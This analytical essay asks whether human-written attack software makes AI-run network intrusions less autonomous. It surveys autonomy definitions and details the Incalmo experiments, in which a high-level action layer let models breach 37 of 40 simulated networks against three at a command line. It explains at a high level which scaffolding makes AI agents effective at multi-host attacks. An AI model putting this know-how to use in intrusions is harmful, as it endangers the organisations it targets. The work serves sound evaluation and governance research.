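# Do human-built attack tools make an AI-run intrusion less autonomous?

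## How AI-run intrusions work and what people build for them

An AI-run intrusion is a break-in to a computer network in which a language model picks the steps. A human operator sets a goal and starts the run. The model then examines the target, gives instructions to software, reads the output and chooses what to try next, until it reaches the goal or stops. Spies and criminals have used language models this way against real organisations since 2025, and researchers do the same on simulated networks to measure what the models can do.

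A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out its choices. This software can be as simple as a program that passes the model's instructions to a computer, but it often does much more, and some packages carry out a whole attack procedure from a command of two or three words. People usually wrote the software beforehand. A run can therefore go from start to finish without a human message after the first and still follow, in places, a method that somebody worked out months earlier. Counts of human messages don't include that contribution, and whether it makes the run less autonomous is debatable.

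### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders mostly describe intrusions in terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups these methods under fifteen goals an intruder may have, and five of them are enough to follow most cases. Reconnaissance is gathering information about the target. Initial access is the first entry into the network, and lateral movement is moving from one computer to others inside it. Privilege escalation is gaining higher permissions than the first entry gave, and exfiltration is stealing data.

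Intruders move back and forth between these stages. MITRE notes that they can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary user's permissions but need higher ones to achieve their goals. The computer exposed to the internet also seldom holds the data they want, so they have to search the network for the one that does and reach it through several machines and accounts.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 theft of personal data from the American credit bureau Equifax as its model case. The attackers got into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found plain-text passwords on one of the servers, used them to get into the database servers, and copied data out of 48 databases.

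A multi-host attack is an intrusion that must pass through several computers to reach its goal. It is harder than breaking into one machine, as the Equifax case shows. The attackers found passwords on one machine that became useful only later, on a different one. An intruder has to remember such finds and connect them. An intruder who fails to break into one server also misses every weakness behind it. The intruder must also keep control of the first machine while working on the second and third, so improvised connections become riskier as the chain grows.

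Singer and colleagues saw all of this go wrong when they gave models from 2024 and 2025 a command line and a prompt that a security expert had helped to write. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the attack. The models also got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of the tasks that did matter. Memory was another problem. In one run, 108 commands left the model with about 54,000 tokens of text to read (a token is a word or part of one), and a single command produced more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

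Models have improved a great deal since. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones because the usual exercises, known as capture-the-flag tasks, test one skill at a time. A full takeover of the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the model was also the first to complete all 32 steps, although it struggled in a hardened network with active defenders. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that longer runs help, with performance rising steadily at each multiplication of the computing budget and no sign of a plateau.

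Larger networks still make intrusions harder for AI models. *RangeFactory* (2026) placed each of 287 attack chains in four versions of a surrounding network. For every model, the share of runs that reached the final goal was about 10 percentage points lower in the largest version than in the smallest.

### The loop of a language-model agent

The software that lets a model carry out such a run is quite simple. A language-model agent is a model in a loop that lets it choose an action, see the result and choose again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular program with particular inputs. After a tool call, the software runs the program, adds the output to the end of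 the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

In this loop, one user message can set off a few tool calls or hundreds, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much the model did by itself. The prompt grows with every call. When it nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues working.

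The prompt contains a lot of human-written text before the operator types anything. Codex supplies general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, and rules on which files the model may change and when it must ask permission to run a command. Users can add standing instructions and extra tools. The permission rules create approval points, where the run waits for a person to allow the next step. The rest influences the run without interrupting it, as it would in an agent that has nothing to do with hacking.

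### Software between the model and its target

Expert human attackers also work in a loop, which Singer and colleagues break into three parts: deciding on a task, carrying it out, and updating the record of what the attacker knows and controls. Software can take over some or all of any part. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, where the model directs its own process. Attack software tends to mix the two, so it makes more sense to order it by how many choices its author has already made.

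The arrangement that leaves the model the most to decide is a command line, where it types commands to a computer that already has standard security tools such as scanners and password crackers. AISI's runs on The Last Ones were close to this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with an ordinary agent loop, the tools of Kali Linux (a version of the Linux operating system made for security testing), some additional security tools and up to 100 million tokens. The people who wrote the scanner decided how a scan works, but the model decides everything else, including which tool to use, with which settings, on which machine, what the output means and when to give up. It can also write tools that it lacks.

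A tool server is a program that offers the model a fixed set of tools to call. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems (Anthropic, *What is Model Context Protocol?*). The server's developer decides which tools exist, what inputs each one takes and how results are formatted. The model chooses which tool to call, when, and with what inputs, which the MCP specification calls "model-controlled". The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not prescribe how users and models interact, so a tool server may or may not include an approval step.

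How much a tool server narrows the model's choices depends on which tools it offers. A tool that runs any command leaves the model as free as a command line would. Even a short list of tools may restrict the model less than it appears to. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source attack frameworks, which are packages of tools, orchestration code and prompts that models use to carry out intrusions. When they cut down the tool set of one framework, CyberStrikeAI, its score hardly changed. Where specialised tools were missing, models wrote Python programs to do the job, though this often failed on hard tasks.

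Written playbooks and prompts are harder to classify because they range from one line to a manual. Their author can recommend an order of work, list methods to try and describe promising signs. The model still makes each choice, and may ignore the advice or apply it badly. Peng and colleagues found that frameworks sometimes did better without their reference material. When they removed the store of security knowledge from a framework called Cruiser, its score rose from 42 to 57, mainly because the store had been directing models to the wrong weaknesses. Facts about the task itself, however, can help a lot. In *RangeFactory*, the best model, Kimi-K3, reached the final goal in 15.4% of runs at the lowest level of task information and in 55.7% two levels up. An inventory of tools would therefore miss some of the most valuable human help, because it is plain text.

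Orchestration code is ordinary software that keeps the state of a run, orders its phases and passes tasks to models. Its developer decides what the phases are, which model gets which role, what information each model receives and when a phase ends. The models decide how to do the work within a phase and what its results mean. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with a single agent that had the same tools and budget. The coordinated system solved more of the 25 capture-the-flag tasks, and its lead was larger on tasks that required several steps of exploitation. Since the tools were the same, the gain must come from how the work was organized.

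However, a more elaborate framework does not always help. Peng and colleagues also ran two general programming agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with very short prompts. The agents scored 72 and 69, ahead of most of the purpose-built frameworks. Those were small stand-alone exercises, and careful bookkeeping may matter more in long attacks across a network. Still, an elaborate framework around a model is weak evidence that the model needed it.

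Of these tools, a high-level action layer leaves the fewest decisions to the model. It accepts a general order such as "scan this network" and carries out the detailed steps itself. Incalmo, built by Singer and colleagues, offers five such orders. Anthropic, which took part in the research, likens it to a translator between the model's plan and the computer's commands. The layer's developers decide how each order is carried out, including how to match a known flaw with a way of exploiting it and how to get data out. The model decides which actions to take, on which machines and in what sequence, and may never write a command for the target.

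Real operators combine these layers. In the best-known case, MITRE records that the group GTG-1002 used programming agents and MCP tools and split its attack into separate tasks, all with "minimal human involvement".

### Two runs that reach the same database

Suppose an operator wants a company's customer records, which sit in a database three computers away from the internet. The operator gives a model this goal and a bare command line, then sends nothing more. The model runs four hundred commands over several hours and gets the records. Along the way, it picks a scanner, misreads the first result, tries again, writes a small program to get into a web server, finds a password there and works out which machine it belongs to.

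A second operator gives the same goal to a model with five ready-made actions and also sends no further instructions. This model issues twelve orders, such as to scan, move to another machine or look for passwords. When one move doesn't help, it picks another. The underlying software turns the orders into four hundred commands, which extract the records. Are the two runs equally autonomous?

There is a fair case that both runs were autonomous, since nobody steered them and in each the model chose the route and recovered from a mistake. Human attackers also use ready-made tools, and nobody considers them less independent for it. But an expert had already answered the hardest technical questions of the second run, and without those answers the model might have made no progress. The lack of human messages during the runs doesn't settle the question, because software with no language model can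 also attack a network without them. Caldera, an older MITRE program that Singer and colleagues also tested, does this by using fixed strategies to pick from a library of more than 1,000 actions.

The answer matters for any rule that would halt AI training once models can attack networks autonomously. If intrusions that use human-built tools count as autonomous, a weaker model can trigger the halt, provided that good attack software exists. If only intrusions without such tools count, the halt comes later, perhaps after operators have begun to do real damage with a weaker model and downloaded attack software. If the rule doesn't specify which intrusions count, developers can choose the test, and they have an obvious interest in a later halt.

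Readers of threat reports face the same difficulty. In October 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) described an agent designed to carry out a full attack "without human intervention". Google's account of a system named exploit_agent followed in November, and Otto (2026) reported it under the headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Both "without human intervention" and "fully automated" would fit either of the two invented runs. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the boundary between AI-assisted and autonomous operations is blurring. Some of that blurring comes from wording like this.

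Some reports also give the AI's share of the work as a percentage, but that figure depends entirely on the unit counted. In the second run, the model's share was 100% counted in orders and 0% counted in commands.

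## Directing a run and deciding things in advance

A person can influence an AI-run intrusion while it is under way or long before it starts. Run-time direction is any choice about how the attack proceeds that a person makes and passes on to the system during a run. Examples include picking the next machine to attack and telling the model that it has misread a result. Saying yes at an approval point is a borderline case, but it counts because saying no would have changed the run.

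A person who only watches a run is not directing it. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the stricter view that anyone who could veto a step is part of the decision. On that view, every run with an off-switch might count as human-directed, even if nobody uses it.

A built-in decision is a choice about how to attack that a person fixed in software before the run, and that the software carries out without asking the model. For example, if a high-level action layer is told to move to another machine and selects the method, the layer's developer made that choice. A playbook that recommends the same method is only advice, but the advice becomes a built-in decision if orchestration code won't continue until the model has followed it. Default settings fall somewhere in between, since the model can change them but may never look at them.

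Setting a goal is different from directing the intrusion. "Get the customer records" leaves open how to get them. "Get the customer records by way of the payroll server" also specifies a route, and an operator can put many such choices into an opening message. A count of human messages would be one in either case. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say that in earlier attacks a person "set the objective and drove the operation forward". With an AI agent, somebody still sets the objective, but nobody has to drive the operation forward. If setting the objective were enough to count as direction, an intrusion could be autonomous only when the AI picked its own victims.

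General knowledge consists of facts and methods that the model may use or ignore, whether they come from its training, a manual or a tool's description. For example, the fact that people reuse passwords is general knowledge, whereas software that tries each password it finds on every machine it can reach has a decision built into it.

### What published definitions count

Most of the best-known definitions of autonomy imply an answer, though none was written with attack frameworks in mind. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it applies to intrusions only by analogy. A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version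 had "human operator" and that the new one drops "human". The glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The word "further" in the Pentagon's definition means that only intervention after activation counts. The weapon's designers make their decisions before then and aren't its operators, so built-in decisions don't make a weapon less autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. It was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although people had decided beforehand what kind of target it would attack.

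The operator's advance choice of target does matter under the directive. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, even if it tracks them and times the shot itself. It isn't clear how this applies to hacking. If the target is the company, the operator who named it has selected the target and the run is semi-autonomous, but if the targets are the computers inside the network and the model picks those, the run is autonomous. Either way, the classification is the same whether the model has a bare command line or five ready-made actions. The wording may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

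*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The user is whoever makes the initial request, so in an intrusion it is the person who starts the run. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator, at the lowest level of autonomy, plans and drives the work. Somebody who starts an intrusion and walks away is an observer, who can read the logs and hit an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene. Whoever wrote the attack framework has no role in this scheme unless they also start the run.

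Feng and colleagues treat tools as a matter of agency, which they distinguish from autonomy and define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it can still be highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this distinction, classing the need for human approval under autonomy and the reversibility of actions under agency.

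Under the autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose, attack tools can raise an agent's autonomy level. Evaluators first run the agent without help. If it fails, a user approves or rejects its steps in the next round, then gives advice in the one after, and so on until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent's level depends on the least involvement that was enough. The test treats the whole software system, including its tools, as the agent. A weak model that needs an expert's hints at a command line but none with a good action layer would therefore score as more autonomous with the layer. If tools were a form of human direction, one would expect the layer to lower its score.

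*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy more broadly, as the capacity to act "without external direction or control". The direction usually comes from a principal, the person or group that the agent acts for, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it could also come from another AI system or a "control mechanism". Orchestration code that fixes the phases of an attack might well be a control mechanism. The paper also contrasts agents that act independently with agents that merely execute predefined workflows. But its six levels of autonomy depend on how much the principal has to oversee or contribute, and a framework author isn't the principal.

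The paper in effect covers attack software under two other headings, efficacy and goal complexity. Tools add to an agent's efficacy, which is its power to affect its surroundings. The ability to break a goal into subgoals is part of goal complexity. So when a framework splits an intrusion into tasks, the run may be just as free of supervision, but it is weaker evidence of how complex a goal the model can handle.

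At least one published measure of autonomy counts decisions built into an agent in advance. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent by reading its orchestration code, without running it. An agent scores lower if its developer fixed the workflow in advance, and higher if the workflow is flexible or has no set end. They class this as part of oversight, which covers how "developers and users may monitor and direct" the agent, so a developer can direct an agent without being present during the run. Tools also affect the score, but for a different reason, which is that a fixed set limits the impact the agent can have. An agent with a fixed set of tools scores in the middle, and one that can execute code freely scores at the top.

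Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for the flow of work and 0.30 for the actions available. Outsiders seem able to judge fairly well how far a developer fixed the order of work, but not what the tools allow. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection only as a preliminary test, because it can't show how users and agents interact.

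Definitions written for hacking don't settle the question either. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concerns agents that can work through a whole attack without "meaningful" human direction. The dispute is over whether an expert's software counts as meaningful direction.

### The argument that tools are hidden direction

Mayoral-Vilches comes closest to arguing in print that human-built attack tools make an AI-run intrusion less autonomous. His example is XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of security flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their staff checked its reports before submission. Mayoral-Vilches adds that people write such a system's prompts, build its attack tools and "guide the decision logic that the AI follows". He concludes that the AI is an assistant, not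 an autonomous hacker.

The staff's checks were enough to make "fully autonomous" an exaggeration. The remark about prompts and tools is more radical, because it would also apply to a system whose work nobody checks. (His view of what AI can do is out of date. He wrote in June 2025 that no fully autonomous system existed, and Claude Mythos Preview has since taken over AISI's simulated network.) Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

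1. To direct a run is to make the choices that settle how it goes.
2. Attack frameworks contain such choices, and people made them.
3. It doesn't matter whether a person makes a choice before the run or during it.
4. So people partly direct any run that goes through a framework.

The opening step is too broad. Whoever left plain-text passwords on an Equifax server greatly affected how that break-in went, but nobody would say that this person directed it. The step is reasonable enough if it is limited to choices about how to attack.

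Frameworks do contain such choices, but most are conditional. A scanner's author decided how it scans a network, but it runs only if somebody asks for a scan. The model may therefore still direct the course of the attack, even though the author decided how one step works. Some built-in decisions also make little difference, as Peng and colleagues found with CyberStrikeAI's tools.

### Does it matter when somebody made the choice?

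The claim about timing is the most doubtful part of the argument, but it has some merit. An operator who studies a network for a month, writes four hundred commands and lets a program run them overnight has directed the attack as fully as one who stays up and types them. Similarly, according to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, when AI agents respond to attacks immediately, human authority moves from approving actions to designing the system beforehand. The people who design such a system still seem to have authority over what it does.

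But the operator with the four hundred commands knew the network. A framework author usually doesn't, and so can't fit choices made in advance to that particular target. A person who directs a run as it happens can see that a password has failed and think of another way in. In an AI-run intrusion, the model has to notice what is unusual about the network and respond to it.

An author can try to get round this by writing rules for many situations, as Caldera's developers did with its fixed strategies. Such rules respond to the target if the author foresaw a similar case. In other cases, they give no guidance or bad guidance. Mayoral-Vilches himself treats adapting to situations that the designers never explicitly programmed as the mark of autonomy, and *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) separates autonomy from automation similarly. By that standard,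 a model that gets past an unforeseen obstacle with human-built tools is acting autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with counting the tools against XBOW.

The timing of a choice matters less than how closely the choice fits the target. A method of scanning suits nearly any network, and a method of exploiting a particular flaw applies to every machine that has the flaw. A route through one company's servers suits only that company, so whoever chose it in advance has directed the attack in a full sense. As a rough measure, the fewer other networks a choice would suit unchanged, the more closely it fits the target.

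The Pentagon's directive applies a similar idea to weapons. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous, because the operator has chosen a specific target group. Selecting only a model of tank doesn't meet that condition. A packaged method for exploiting a common flaw is more like selecting a model of tank, because it doesn't identify a specific target.

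Even a very specific decision can be outdated by the time it is carried out. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original order still applies to them. A cyberattack plan has the same weakness. If the defenders change their passwords after the plan's author last checked, whatever adjusts the plan makes the choices from then on.

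### A designer who fixes everything beforehand

A framework author knows little about the target, unlike the all-knowing designer in a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its past and laws allow only one future. She works out that a zygote of a particular make-up, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she creates that zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned.

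Mele based his zygote argument on this story, and Fischer quotes the argument in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011). Its first premise is that Ernie is not a free agent and isn't morally responsible for anything, because of the way his zygote came about. The second is that he doesn't differ significantly in these respects from anyone else in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion because he is undecided about whether Ernie is free.

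That is the claim that bears on attack software, because it concerns a designer who did everything beforehand and then left. Fischer rejects it. Suppose Ernie's parents were an ordinary couple who conceived him by accident. Their intentions would have no bearing on whether he was responsible for what he did at thirty. Fischer doesn't think it would matter if they had wanted a child, or even if they had conceived him believing he would one day do it. If the parents' intentions are irrelevant, it is hard to see why Diana's would count. Fischer concedes that people who start from Diana's case are inclined to the opposite view, and calls the result a stalemate.

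In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), De Marco and Cyr compare Ernie with victims of what they call mid-life manipulation, such as Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes him decide to kill someone. The difference between Plum and Ernie closely resembles the difference between directing a run while it happens and building the decisions in beforehand. Many people judge that neither man is responsible, which gives some support to the claim that timing doesn't matter. Plum may not be responsible because his manipulators bypassed his own capacities, but that doesn't explain the judgment about Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

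The comparison with a framework author fails because Diana knows what Ernie will do. Todd points out in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* that she isn't nervous about it, and takes this as a sign that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise. Framework authors can't be that confident, because they may not know who will use their software, against which network or for what purpose, and they couldn't predict the course of the run even if they did.

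Diana also made Ernie himself, while a framework author makes things for a model to use. The company that trained the model is more like Diana, although it can't foresee particular runs either. The philosophers are also mainly arguing about moral responsibility, which may not require autonomy. De Marco and Cyr report that Fischer later suggested that our unease about manipulated people is really about their autonomy, and that people can be responsible without it. So even if Fischer is right that Ernie is responsible, it doesn't follow that Ernie is autonomous, let alone that a model is.

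### Metasploit and the training data

Human intruders often use Metasploit, a package of ready-made attack tools. Its developers made many choices about how to attack without seeing the targets, but they don't direct the intruders. Mayoral-Vilches puts Metasploit at the level of manual tools, where the human still makes every decision. If the developers' choices leave a human user fully in charge, it is hard to see why they would make a model that calls the same tool less autonomous.

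A beginner may be unable to break into a system without Metasploit, but the break-in is still the beginner's own doing. We think less of the beginner's skill for needing the tool, but we don't consider them any less independent. The same reasoning applies to a model that may need Metasploit, even though an expert uses it to save time.

A better answer is that Metasploit does nothing until its user gives it a command. Tools of this kind, Mayoral-Vilches writes, "execute commands but don't suggest what to do next". Tool servers and high-level action layers also run only when the model calls them. Orchestration code, by contrast, calls the model, gives it a task and may determine when the task is finished. A human intruder who had to follow someone else's list of steps in order would have much less control over the attack than one who chose which tools to use. The comparison with Metasploit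 is therefore a good defence of tools that the model calls, but a poor one of software that directs the model's next step.

Training data are another problem for the argument. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including security manuals, accounts of past break-ins and working attack code. This text contains many human choices about how to attack, made in advance by people who never saw the target. If such choices amount to direction, then people partly direct even a run in which the AI has only a command line, and no AI could carry out an autonomous intrusion. Human hackers couldn't either, since they learn from one another. A supporter of the argument can accept this and treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but must then explain why tools reduce it more than training does.

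The most plausible reason is that, to use what it learned, a model has to recall a method, judge whether the method suits the target machine, adapt it and notice if it fails. An action layer can do all of that without the model seeing it. The difference is smaller if the model reproduces a memorised attack word for word, because the same attack packaged as a tool would have the same human author and fit as many networks. Even then, the model can rewrite its own version if that version fails, whereas if a sealed tool fails, the model can only try different inputs or look for another way.

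The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its fourth step. People partly direct a run if their software assigns the model's tasks in an order they fixed, or if they built the attack for the target network. They don't direct it by writing a tool that runs only when the model calls it and that would work just as well on thousands of other networks, though they do help with the attack, perhaps decisively.

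## High-level action layers: the Incalmo experiments

A tool can help an attack decisively without directing it. Researchers can measure that help by running the same models with and without the tool. The most detailed experiments of this kind tested Incalmo, a high-level action layer from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first tried it on ten simulated networks in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, and later versions of the paper include forty.

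All the models in the paper date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones depend less on the layer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through one of the networks in two of five trials with only a command line. Without the layer, though, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tried.

### How Incalmo divides the work

The model plans the attack using Incalmo's five orders, which the paper calls tasks, and programs called task agents carry them out. Most task agents are ordinary code that people wrote in advance and, despite the name, contain no language model.

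| Task | What the model chooses | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Which machine scans which part of the network | Which scanning programs to run, and with which settings |
| Move to another machine | The starting point and the target | Which weakness or stolen password to use, and how |
| Gain higher permissions | The machine | Which flaw to use, and how |
| Search for information | The machine | Where to look for data and passwords |
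| Steal data | The machine that holds the data | The route by which the data leave the network |

The model issues commands as short Python functions. It can also use them to look up information, such as which machines it already controls. If a function contains a mistake, Incalmo returns the error message and the model can try again. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or when time runs out.

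Three services support the tasks. The first reads the output of each command and records any new machines, programs and passwords in a database, so the model doesn't have to find them in pages of text. The second uses the database to compute attack paths, which show how the attacker could get into a given machine, and from where. The third controls captured machines, using parts that Incalmo borrows from Caldera, the MITRE program that attacks networks without a language model. These parts deliver commands to the machines but don't choose them.

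The path service blurs the division between planning and execution. When a model queries it for ways to reach a database, a search algorithm returns a list of options, so the software has done some of the planning. The model still has to decide to query the service and then choose from the list.

A single task can contain a lot of expertise. When the model orders a move to another machine, the task agent looks up the target's known weaknesses through the path service, finds a matching attack in a library and runs it. If the library has no match, the task fails. In the ten-network version, the library held nine attacks, which was enough for every network in the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind, and that an attack on real networks would need more.

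The model gets little information about its target. The opening prompt contains the goal (reach any critical machines and take any critical data), about 150 lines on how to use Incalmo, and a range of network addresses. Only the addresses change from one network to another. The model has to discover the layout, the weaknesses and the location of the data itself.

### Forty simulated networks

The test networks, collectively named MHBench, have between 22 and 50 machines each. Singer and colleagues designed ten of them by hand. One is a copy of the Equifax network, with 48 databases to steal data from. In another, based on the attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, the goal is to gain control of 15 machines that operate industrial equipment. Others have simpler shapes, such as a chain in which each machine holds the password to another.

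An algorithm generated the other thirty networks, each with two to four subnetworks of seven to fifteen machines. It chose 30% of the machines beyond the outermost subnetwork as targets. It then created a route to each target, randomly choosing a known software flaw or a configuration mistake for each step. A separate program checked that an attacker could get through.

Each system had five 75-minute trials on every network. The networks had no defenders, and no attack required discovering a new flaw. These conditions made the networks easier for every system to break into than real networks.

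Some of the test conditions probably favour Incalmo. Its library covers the flaws that the designers put into the networks, whereas a model at a command line has to recall or write an attack for each one. The time limit may also favour Incalmo, because a model that works out every command itself needs more steps. A real attacker could let a run continue for days, and AISI has found that models get further into a simulated network when they have more compute.

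### Thirty-seven networks against three

Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner. The best system that gave the model a command line, also using Sonnet 4, succeeded on three. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the surrounding software and the instructions that came with it.

"Success" here means the system got at least one key asset, either a critical machine or a piece of critical data, in at least one of the five trials. A system that stole one database out of 48 and failed completely in the other four trials would count as successful. Singer and colleagues justify taking the best of five by arguing that an attacker can keep trying until something works. That is reasonable for a network nobody is watching, but on a defended network a few failed attempts could alert the defenders.

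Incalmo was fairly reliable, however. It got at least one asset in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on another nine, so between 149 and 176 of the 200 trials succeeded. The low bar for success therefore explains little of the gap between 37 networks and three.

In the ten-network version, at least one model took every asset on each of five networks. On four others, the models took only some of the assets, often because they stopped after reaching one goal, although the path service could have shown them further routes. Only Claude Haiku 3.5 captured every target in all five trials, and it did so only on the Colonial Pipeline copy.

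The Equifax copy was among the easier networks for a model with Incalmo. All six models in the main comparison stole some of the data, and four stole all of it. Sonnet 3.5 took 54 minutes to steal everything in the 48 databases, and the most expensive runs cost about $15 in model use.

Singer and colleagues also tried PentestGPT, a system that suggests commands for a person to type. A researcher typed them exactly as given, added no ideas, and ended the trial if the system twice failed to produce a usable command. PentestGPT got nothing on any of the ten hand-built networks. These trials contained far more human messages than the Incalmo trials because a person handled every command, but that person made no choices about the attack. Counting messages would rank the PentestGPT trials as more human-directed, even though humans contributed far more to the method through Incalmo's code.

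### Why the command line defeated the models

Singer and colleagues wrote a solution to each network by hand and compared the models' logs with it to find out where the command-line runs failed. The solution for the Equifax copy has 246 steps. At the command line, the models never covered more than 30% of the steps on any of the ten hand-built networks, and on some they covered only 1%. With Incalmo, the best result ranged from 48% to 100% across the networks. On the Equifax copy, four models went from under 1% to over 99%.

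The finding that about half or more of the models' commands were irrelevant comes from two of these networks, the Equifax copy and one of the chains. The researchers marked a command as irrelevant if the solution never used that program on that machine, and then checked by hand that the model hadn't found another valid approach. They checked only the relevant commands for mistakes in execution, such as wrong settings.

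The share of irrelevant attempts makes the models look worse than they were, because the models, unlike the researchers, didn't know where the weaknesses were. Any intruder in an unfamiliar network, including a human expert, tries things that turn out to be useless, so some of those attempts were sensible guesses. The paper doesn't measure how many irrelevant attempts a human expert would make.

The mistakes in execution may have done more harm, because one could ruin every later step. In some runs, a model scanned a machine with the wrong settings and missed the flaw that would have let it in. It then gave up on the machine and tried other methods instead of repeating the scan, and it never reached the rest of the network.

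Incalmo makes both kinds of failure less likely. The task agents choose the settings, so the model can't get them wrong, and a list of five tasks leaves much less room for irrelevant ideas. But the list also in effect gives the model a hint about which kinds of action are worth trying, since it can only scan, move, gain permissions, search and steal. Incalmo has no task for guessing passwords by brute force, which some models spent time on at the command line even though it was no use on the networks examined.

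### Taking Incalmo apart

Singer and colleagues ran a series of ablations, removing or replacing one part of Incalmo at a time, to find out which part accounted for the gap between 37 and three.

One ablation replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. The models could still consult the services, but none of the nine obtained any asset on the ten hand-built networks.

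The 19 actions mirrored the library that the task agents use, and they included ready-made attacks. The models still made no progress, even though they no longer had to write their own attacks. Their failure therefore can't have been due only to a lack of technical skill in exploiting flaws. They also couldn't choose the right small action for each situation and combine several of them, as the task agents do in the full version.

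The difference can't all be credited to the five tasks, though, because the 19 actions also took away the freedom of a command line. With a command line and a good prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had stolen 11 of 25 files on one of the chain networks, but it stole none with the 19 actions. A fixed list of small actions may combine the disadvantages of both approaches, since the model has to work out the details but can't improvise. Testing the 19 actions alongside a free command line would have separated the two effects.

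Removing the model's access to the state and path services had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks attacked successfully by one to five, depending on the model. Some models could still take every asset on some networks. The task agents kept their own access to the services, so this ablation measures only the value of letting the model query them directly. Keeping good records is probably more valuable, because a task agent can't use passwords the attacker has found without a record of them.

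In another set of ablations, run on three networks, the researchers kept the five tasks but replaced task agents with copies of Sonnet 3.5, which was also the planner. Each copy had to work out the commands itself. The system obtained nothing on any of the three networks when models replaced all the task agents, but it succeeded on all three when a model replaced only the agent that moves to other machines.

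A model from 2024 could write working attacks to move to another machine, provided that dependable code did everything else. Anyone who thinks of Incalmo as a collection of expert attacks would expect the opposite, because moving to another machine usually means breaking into it and relies more than any other task on the library of ready-made attacks. The researchers judged the models promising at four of the five tasks. The exception was searching a captured machine for data and passwords, which sounds much simpler than breaking in.

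The likely explanation is that small failure rates add up over a long attack. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't recover from a mistake would complete the 246 steps of the Equifax copy in only about 8% of runs. Real models recover from some mistakes, and stealing a single database takes far fewer steps, but failures still add up. Five unreliable parts can make success very rare even if any one of them alone would cause only a few failures.

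These results also show that dividing the labour wasn't enough by itself. The version in which models did everything still had a planner, five tasks and separate agents for each, and it failed. Human-written code inside the tasks made the difference, at least for Sonnet 3.5. However, each model had only ten interactions with the computer to finish a task, a limit the researchers set because of the cost, which could reach $30 a trial. With more interactions, the models might have done better.

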